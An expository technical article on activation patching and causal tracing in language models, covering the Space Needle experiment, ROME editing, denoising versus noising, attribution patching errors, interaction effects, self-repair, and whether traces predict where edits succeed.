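# Activation patching and causal tracing beyond a single transformer: what carries over and what fails

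## Activation patching and causal tracing in one language model

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means the copied state carried something the output depends on. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms that people can understand.

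Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts. They worked on a single model and could read and overwrite every state inside it. Many AI systems are harder to study this way. An image generator may join a text encoder to a separate image network, a question-answering system may pass search results to a language model, and several agents may work on one task by sending each other text. How much of the method carries over to such systems depends on details of the original experiment.

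### The inside of a transformer

GPT-2 XL, the model in that experiment, is a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of 48 layers.

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). The attention block moves information between positions: at each token it computes a weighted mixture of the vectors at that token and at earlier ones. It consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there:

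h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at token i after layer l, a is what the attention block adds, and m is what the MLP block adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because h is a sum, a researcher can patch at a coarse site, the whole vector, or at a finer one, such as the output of a single block or head. The sum also keeps earlier contributions in the stream, so information always has some route, called a bypass, around the block or head under study.

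### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians studied the problem underlying activation patching long before transformers existed. A treatment often affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and partly by other routes, and they wanted to know how much of the effect passes through the mediator. Holding the mediator constant gives the direct effect, but Pearl (2001) pointed out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that in a nonlinear system no choice of variables to hold constant isolates the indirect effect. He defined the indirect effect as the change in the outcome when the treatment stays at its baseline and the mediator takes the value it would have had under treatment. Nobody can arrange this for a patient, who either took the drug or did not, but a researcher can run a neural network twice and copy the mediator's state from the treated run into the baseline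 run.

Vig and colleagues brought this causal mediation analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, note that the altered input in that study differed from the original by one pronoun, "he" for "she". Geiger and colleagues used the same operation, which they called interchange intervention, to study whether a network's internal states correspond to the variables of a human-readable causal model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat all these names as labels for one standard tool, and credit Meng and colleagues with the version that uses random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for the noise version and others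 for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one.

### Three runs on the Space Needle

Causal tracing needs three runs of the model. One prompt Meng and colleagues used is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands, and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The model loses part of the information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
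3. In the patched run, the model again starts from the noisy embeddings, but at one token and one layer the researchers overwrite the state with its value from the clean run. All later computation proceeds from there without further interference.

Write P for the probability of the correct answer in a given run. Then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a site = P(patched at that site) − P(corrupted)

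The total effect is how much the noise degrades the model's output. The indirect effect is how much the output recovers when one state is restored. It follows Pearl's definition, in which the input stays corrupted while the mediator takes its clean value. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps the indirect effect across the model.

The noise has to be strong. When Meng and colleagues tried noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly tell the sites apart.

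The main experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The reported average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the map stood out. The first, in the last layers at the last token, was expected because the model computes its answer from the state there. The second was a new finding, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example), several words before the model has to produce an answer. Restoring the single state at layer 15 for that token gave an average indirect effect of 8.7%, about 47% of the total effect.

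The appendix to the same paper gives a lower peak for what appears to be the same measurement, a probability of 15.0% after restoration, which would be a gain of about 6.5 points, or 35% of the total. The appendix also gives 15.0% for a different measurement, so the number may have been copied by mistake. The percentages for different sites do not add up to 100, because restoring the final state at the last token repairs all of the damage (nothing comes after it) and neighbouring layers at one token carry largely the same information. An indirect effect of 47% is therefore no evidence that the remaining 53% happens somewhere else.

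The pattern is also an average, and individual prompts can differ from it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. The larger models GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) gave broadly similar maps, but attention in the first layers had a more visible role.

### From states to MLP blocks, and from blocks to weights

A hidden state at layer 15 contains whatever the layers below have added, so the map does not by itself show whether MLP or attention blocks produced the effect. Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of MLP blocks, and separately only those of attention blocks, across ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect reached 6.6% for MLP outputs and 1.6% for attention outputs. Restoring a single block's output generally had a negligible effect, which the researchers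 took as a sign that the information builds up over many layers.

They then tested what happens when the MLP blocks are cut out of the causal chain. In the patched run they restored a clean hidden state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so that the restored state could not influence them. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. This suggests that a clean state in a low layer helps only if the MLP blocks above it can process it, and that this processing is done by the higher layers. Freezing the attention blocks in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. This test is better evidence for the role of the MLP blocks than the comparison of 6.6% with 1.6%, because it shows that the effect of restoring a low-layer state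 depends on them.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from this that the middle MLP blocks store facts about a subject. At the last token of the subject's name, these blocks would take in a vector that identifies the subject and output a vector with properties of that subject, which attention in later layers would copy to the end of the prompt. If so, changing the weights of one such block should change the stored fact.

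Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of a middle MLP block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the block's inner activation at the last subject token, averaged over texts in which different random words precede the name. The value v is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, and an optimization procedure finds it. The edited matrix is

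Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The researchers estimated the matrix C from Wikipedia text. It describes how keys usually vary and is used to limit disturbance to other stored facts.

So Meng and colleagues used the trace to choose the token and range of layers to edit. They also tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and their effect on rephrased prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the trace. On a test set of 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original answer in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, the correct answer still had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues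 took this as confirmation of the trace, but others have since disputed that inference.

### Denoising and noising

Causal tracing puts a clean state into a corrupted run, an operation called denoising. The reverse operation, noising, puts a corrupted state into the clean run and measures how much worse the output becomes. For either operation, the corrupted run can use a different prompt instead of random noise.

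According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They give the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C works only when both A and B are right, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, and noising A alone leaves it intact.

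The second arrangement occurs in real models. A common test task is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When an experimenter disables one of them, backup heads partly compensate, so noising makes the name mover look less important than it is.

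A strong denoising effect at one site does not mean that the important computation happened there, because a restored state carries the results of everything upstream of it. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and produces "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron, while noising also finds the head and the embeddings of both words. The layer-15 result has the same limitation, which the experiment with frozen MLP outputs was meant to overcome.

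Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two measurements the interaction effect, meaning the part of a site's measured effect that depends on what the bypass carries at the same time. They also use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that noising measures, although Pearl's definition matches denoising, so readers comparing papers have to check which quantity the term refers to.

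### Choosing the corruption and the metric

Random noise is easy to apply, but it removes information about the subject indiscriminately. The alternative is to swap the prompt for a similar one. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" finds sites that process information about the landmark. Using an Italian version of the sentence instead finds sites that represent the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds sites that select which property to recall. Each pair finds only sites that respond to the difference between its two prompts. For example, replacing one landmark with another would not reveal a site that makes the model name a place at all.

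Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice between Gaussian noise and swapped prompts matters. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL in groups of neighbouring layers. With Gaussian noise they found the clear peak around layer 16 that they expected from earlier work. With swapped prompts the peak was not prominent. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapped prompts gave the sharper result.

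Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never met in training, and the name movers in GPT-2 small offer some support. On clean prompts, these heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they behave the same way with the two names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The researchers then restored the clean states of the heads that steer the name movers. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the model reached 1.04 under swapping and 0.49 under noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

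The prominence of the last subject token also depends partly on the output measure. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. Another common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Using swapped prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference.

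Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already pushed the probability down to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03, so a harmful head appears to have little effect. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads in GPT-2 small for this reason, but found both when they used the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look like an improvement.

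A third setting is the number of layers to patch together. Patching groups of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The 6.6% figure for MLP blocks comes from patching ten-layer groups, with noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, so all three choices may have sharpened that peak. The result for the whole hidden state at layer 15 does not involve groups. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swapped prompts wherever a suitable pair exists, measuring logit difference, and patching single layers before groups. They tested only decoder-only language models with up to 6 billion parameters.

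### Path patching

Replacing a state changes the input to every later computation that uses it. Path patching limits the change to one chosen receiver, while every other component still receives the original value. Zhang and Nanda credit the technique to Wang and colleagues and to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

Path patching can distinguish structures that ordinary patching cannot. Suppose head A affects the output and head B receives input from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second. The frozen-MLP experiment was already a step in this direction because it blocked one family of paths and left the others open.

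Single-site patching can miss much of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject's name ("John" in the example), they found at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They concluded that recovering the whole circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection. When they instead corrupted the first mention of each name, they found all three name movers with almost every technique, so the earlier misses were partly due to the choice of token.

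### Attribution patching

Exact patching is slow because every site needs its own run. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 hidden states. With ten noise samples and 1,000 facts, that makes 4.8 million patched runs, and patching single heads or neurons would add more.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes for very small changes in a state, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all states together. Let a be the state at a site, δ the difference between that state and its replacement, and M the output measure. Then

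exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is right if the output changes linearly as the state moves from a to a + δ, but usually it does not. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They found that most of the curvature arises in the network downstream of the site. Its size had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the patched component itself, and correcting for only the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

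They measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the error and divided it by the range of true effects. The result varied from 7.4% to 68.7%. In all five models they tried, it was below 23% for indirect object identification and above 40% for factual recall. In one GPT-2 case, a head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching.

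Adding the second-order term requires one more backward pass. On the easiest combination, it cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On one difficult combination, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%; splitting the correction into several small steps brought the error down to 18%. For factual recall on Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell only from 53% to 51%, and to 49% with five steps. The estimate is therefore good enough to shortlist sites for factual recall, the task causal tracing was built for, but is a poor substitute for exact patching.

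In an October 2026 follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang observed that many errors on one prompt share a sign, and that a given component tends to be wrong in the same way from prompt to prompt. They therefore measure some effects exactly and use the errors they find to adjust the other estimates. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, such as those in a causal trace, the correction removed 75 to 79% of the error. They project that it saves computing time overall only after a few thousand prompts. All these estimates also need a gradient, so every step between the site and the output has to be differentiable.

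## What the method assumes about the model it is applied to

Many AI systems consist of modules, which are separately built parts such as an image encoder, a search engine or an agent. In a pipeline, one module's output is another's input, and the interface between two modules is the data passed between them, such as vectors, a ranked list or text.

Researchers usually conclude from a patching result that a certain site carries what the output depends on. That conclusion needs seven assumptions.

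1. Access: the researcher can read and overwrite every state between the input and the output. A pipeline violates this if one of its modules is a commercial model that returns only text.
2. Alignment: each state in the clean run has a counterpart at the same place in the corrupted run. A pipeline violates this if two agents exchange four messages in one run and six in the other.
3. Repeatability: the runs differ only by the corruption and the patch. A pipeline violates this if a module samples its output at random, or if a search index changes between runs.
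4. One measurable output: a single number captures the behaviour under study in every run. A pipeline that produces an image or a long series of actions has no such number until someone chooses a way to score it.
5. Complete corruption: the damage removes the relevant information from every route to the output, and removes nothing else. A pipeline violates this if the researcher corrupts a caption while the picture beside it still shows the same fact.
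6. Separability: the researcher can score sites one at a time, because the effect of each does not depend on the state of the others. A pipeline violates this if two retrieved documents both contain the answer and either is enough.
7. Compatibility: later parts of the system process a patched state as they process states that arise normally. A pipeline violates this if the patch gives a module a vector unlike any it received in training.

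GPT-2 XL meets the access and repeatability assumptions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a neural network as a deterministic system, in which a given input and intervention always produce the same states and output. The noise in causal tracing is random, but an experimenter can draw it once and use it in both the corrupted and the patched run.

With a module that samples its output, the difference between two single runs mixes the effect of the patch with chance, so the researcher has to average over many runs. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee plans the number of runs n with Hoeffding's inequality:

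n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With enough runs, n, the average falls within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes more than 18,000. The researcher also has to fix n in advance, because the guarantee fails if they stop when the results look good.

Token positions align automatically when the corruption is noise, because noise doesn't change the number of tokens. When the corruption is a swapped prompt, the two prompts must have the same number of tokens for their positions to match.

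A language model also has a natural output measure, but researchers can lose information when they process it further. A common step is to rescale the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

recovery = (g(patched) − g(corrupted)) / (g(clean) − g(corrupted))

Here g is the chosen score, such as the logit difference. Asiaee clips the result to the range 0 to 1 so that the statistical bounds apply. A site that works against the right answer then gets 0, the same as a site that does nothing.

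The assumption of complete corruption fails even in the original experiment. The correct answer kept some of its probability after the noise, perhaps partly because the rest of the prompt was intact and "is in downtown" still narrows the answer to a city. Zhang and Nanda's results on the name movers suggest that noise also damages things it should not affect. Separability and compatibility also fail inside a single transformer, but a small pipeline gives the simplest example of how separability fails.

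### A reader that sees a question and a message

Suppose one module reads a question and writes a message about it. A second module, the reader, receives both the question and the message and gives an answer. The message is the site under study, and the reader's direct access to the question is the bypass. Assume the probability of the correct answer is as follows.

| Question the reader sees | Message | Probability of the correct answer |
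|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.9 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0.1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0.3 |
| clean | corrupted | 0.2 |

The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Denoising the message raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.2, which is a quarter of the total. Noising it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, an effect of 0.7, which is seven eighths of the total.

Both measurements are correct. The message might read "the second of the two cities", which is of little use unless the reader has the right question. Restoring the message alone adds 0.2, and restoring the question alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both are clean, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

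Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive this decomposition for any site. Write Y(b, s) for the output when the bypass is in state b and the site in state s, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

interaction: INT = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

Denoising measures the PIE and noising measures the NIE. Adding the first and third lines gives the second, so NIE = PIE + INT. The total effect is PIE + INT plus the pure direct effect, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), which is the 0.1 that the question contributes alone. ROME's indirect effect compares a patched run with a corrupted run, so it is the PIE. It excludes the interaction, so a site that contributes mostly through the interaction will hardly show up on a causal trace.

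If the bypass is removed, the reader sees only the message. Restoring the message then restores the reader's whole input, so the probability returns to 0.9 whatever the message contains. Corrupting the message lowers it to 0.1. Denoising and noising both give an effect of 0.8, and the interaction is zero. The message appears to explain everything because of how the pipeline is wired. The result would be the same whether the reader used one word of the message or all of it, so it doesn't show which part matters. To find that out, the researcher has to patch part of the message, such as one sentence, and the rest of the message then becomes a bypass.

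### The bypass inside a transformer

In a transformer, information can bypass any attention head or MLP block through the residual stream. The bypass around an attention head is the stream as it arrives at the layer, plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. The bypass around a single-token state in Meng and colleagues' map is the states at the other tokens. Only a patch that replaced the states at all tokens after some layer would leave no bypass, and it would restore the full output by construction, as the message does in the second version of the pipeline.

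How large the interaction gets depends on three things. Let δ_M be the change in the site's output between the clean and the corrupted run, δ_B the change in what the bypass carries, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

H̄ is the average of ∇²Ψ, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, over the parallelogram with the four runs at its corners. Noising moves the site's contribution along one side while the bypass is clean, and denoising moves it along the opposite side while the bypass is corrupted. If Ψ is linear, the output changes equally along both sides and the two measurements agree. Curvature makes them differ, and the difference can grow with the size of the change at the site or in the bypass. The error of attribution patching also depends on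 second derivatives, but it pairs the change at the site with itself instead of with the change in the bypass.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers gradually moved the patched state of six heads from its clean value to its altered value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The interaction is mostly absent from transformers that the program Tracr compiles from human-written code, where each variable has its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 compiled models, no site and pair of inputs gave an interaction above 0.00001. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits, but the tests don't show how a method handles the interactions in a trained model.

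To see whether the difference matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by noising and again by denoising, for several tasks and models. They then computed the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | How the altered prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
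| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | the two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one pronoun | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | all names replaced, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | all names replaced, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
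| Completing a later year | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings generally agree better when the two prompts are closer. Causal tracing needs strong noise to produce a usable total effect, so δ_M and δ_B are both likely to be large, and the bound then allows a large interaction.

### Heads that a ranking misses

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good test case because earlier researchers worked out the roles of the model's heads by disabling them in groups as well as one by one. They assigned 26 of the 144 heads to the circuit. The table shows how much the logit difference changed for six of these heads, as measured by Vaidvanathan and colleagues and averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, along with each head's rank among the 144.

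| Layer and head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | backup for the name movers | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | steers the name movers | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | works against the right name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) |

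A researcher who used only noising would conclude that head 9.6, one of the three name movers, harms the model. Its interaction is −1.558 because its contribution is large when the rest of the model has the wrong input and negative when the rest has the right one. A researcher who used only denoising would discard head 8.6, because the signal it sends to later heads is useless while those heads are still processing the wrong names.

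Using more similar prompts does not solve the problem. When the two prompts differ only in the order of the names, the interaction shrinks and the rankings nearly match, but noising then ranks all four heads of the same type as head 5.5 outside the top 26. This happens because both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both. The averages also hide wide variation across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

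Patching several heads together reveals another kind of interaction, which scores for single heads don't show. Disabling the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works, and disabling them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is disabled, they push the output towards the wrong name, and disabling them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

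Single-head scores also don't reliably show which heads are backups. When the name movers were disabled, the effect of backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming the output (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions with the model as a whole, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were active, so "backup" may be the wrong description of those three.

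### Self-repair

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their behaviour to make up for a disabled part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing a whole attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and would have been an obvious explanation for the redundancy.

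Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They compared the change in that logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the logit through the residual stream. Self-repair is the difference:

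self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this compensation, in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, though on some tokens the model did better without the head. The amount varied so much from token to token that the researchers reject simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

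Possibly 30% of the repair involves no change in the later heads or MLP blocks at all. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and whatever remains is amplified. For a head whose output reaches only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

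Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scaling masks more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Analysts often treat LayerNorm as linear or ignore it, and here they would miss a cause of the result.

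A small effect in a noising experiment is weak evidence that a site does little when the model runs normally. It does show that the model can do without the site, which for some purposes is more useful to know.

### Searching for sets of sites

If sites cannot be scored one at a time, a researcher can look for the set that has the largest joint effect. Trying every set is impossible, since GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads and about 17 billion billion ways to choose ten of them. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with an optimization problem.

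Each component i receives a number m_i between 0 and 1. At 0 the component computes its state as usual, at 1 it takes the state from the run on the altered prompt, and in between it takes a weighted mixture. Since the output now changes smoothly with the m_i, gradient descent can adjust all of them together. The algorithm minimizes

1 / (1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i)

where ℓ is the average change in the chosen output measure. The λ₁ term keeps the set small. The λ₂ term is largest when m_i is 0.5 and so pushes each value towards a clear yes or no. Both weights start low and rise during the run. The algorithm stops when the number of components with m_i above 0.5 has fallen to the size the researcher asked for.

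The main tests measured gender bias. In a sentence such as "The technician told the customer that she", the researchers compared the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation, then patched in attention weights from the same sentence with "he". They compared their joint search with two simpler methods: top-k, which takes the k heads with the highest individual scores, and a greedy method, which adds one head at a time. When each method chose 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium on the WinoGender dataset, top-k reached a score of 0.191, the joint search 0.203 and the greedy method 0.208. The run times were 2.8 minutes for top-k, 1.6 minutes for the joint search and almost six hours for the greedy method, though the greedy run continued up to 40% of the heads.

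In this model, the gain over individual scores is about 6%, and the main advantage of the joint search is speed. Llama-3.2-1B gives stronger evidence against separability. On the same dataset, as top-k selection increased from 10% to 40% of the heads, the joint effect of the selected heads fell from 0.450 to 0.366, even though each added head had the next-highest individual score. With the joint search, the effect rose from 0.366 to 2.449 over the same range. At 10%, the joint search found a set with a smaller effect than top-k did, so gradient descent does not guarantee the best set.

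When Yan and colleagues searched over attention heads and MLP neurons in one pool, the search selected almost only neurons, partly because GPT-2 medium has 24,576 of them. Treating each layer's neurons as one block solved this. In LLaMA-13B, the search then returned eight heads and two MLP blocks as the best set of ten components for a variable-binding task.

Joint search only partly answers the objection about separability. It finds a set with a large combined effect but does not divide that effect among the members, so the 0.5 in the two-module example remains undivided. Because it patches altered states into the original run, it is a form of noising, and its result includes the interaction between the set and everything outside it. It also needs a gradient through every step from the patched states to the output, so a researcher could apply it within a module but not directly across an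 interface made of text or a ranked list. Its objective does not penalize combinations of states that the model would never produce, which are a separate problem.

### States outside the normal range

Two of the parallelogram's four corners are ordinary runs. The other two are hybrids, which combine a clean contribution with a corrupted bypass or the reverse. Every patching experiment measures the output at one of these hybrids, though perhaps no input would produce them. Compatibility is the assumption that the model processes hybrids as it does ordinary states.

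Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show geometrically how easily a patch leaves the normal range. Suppose a model's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. A patch can combine the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, r). The result, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, although both sources were natural. If the experimenter tries enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

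Grant and colleagues then examined three methods that researchers already use. The first adds the average difference between two groups of states. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into a few active features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in a state encode a variable and swaps only those. All three produced patched states that lay further from the natural ones than natural states lie from each other. Grant and colleagues add that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

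Whether a patched state's deviation from normal states does harm depends on what the later layers do with it. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the deviation disappears. Such cases are called harmless. In cases called pernicious, the unusual state activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. The output may then change as the researcher's hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason, or the patch may change behaviour in situations that the experiment does not test. A deviation that is harmless to a claim about the final output can still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

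As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment search with an added term that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the deviation without lowering accuracy. Ordinary activation patching has no training step, so researchers can only check for deviations afterwards.

A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), automates such a check. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's states on normal inputs, and scores a patched state a by its Mahalanobis distance,

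D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

which measures how far a lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. By default it flags states with D above 2. It labels a flagged state harmless if the patch changed the output by less than 10% of the original difference between the runs, and pernicious otherwise.

Both thresholds need caution. In a Gaussian distribution with d dimensions, a typical state lies at a distance of about √d, or 28 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, so a cutoff of 2 would flag almost every normal state unless the distance is rescaled for the number of dimensions. A large effect does not prove that a patch activated an abnormal pathway, since a successful patch at an important site also produces a large effect. Researchers can use the check to choose which results to examine again, but not to determine which are valid.

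### Whether a trace shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, but even a sound trace may not support that use. They compared tracing results with edit success only as averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the two also match for individual facts.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP outputs at every layer, in windows of five layers, and kept the highest value across tokens. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

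If facts are easiest to change where the trace locates them, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but these methods still edited them successfully.

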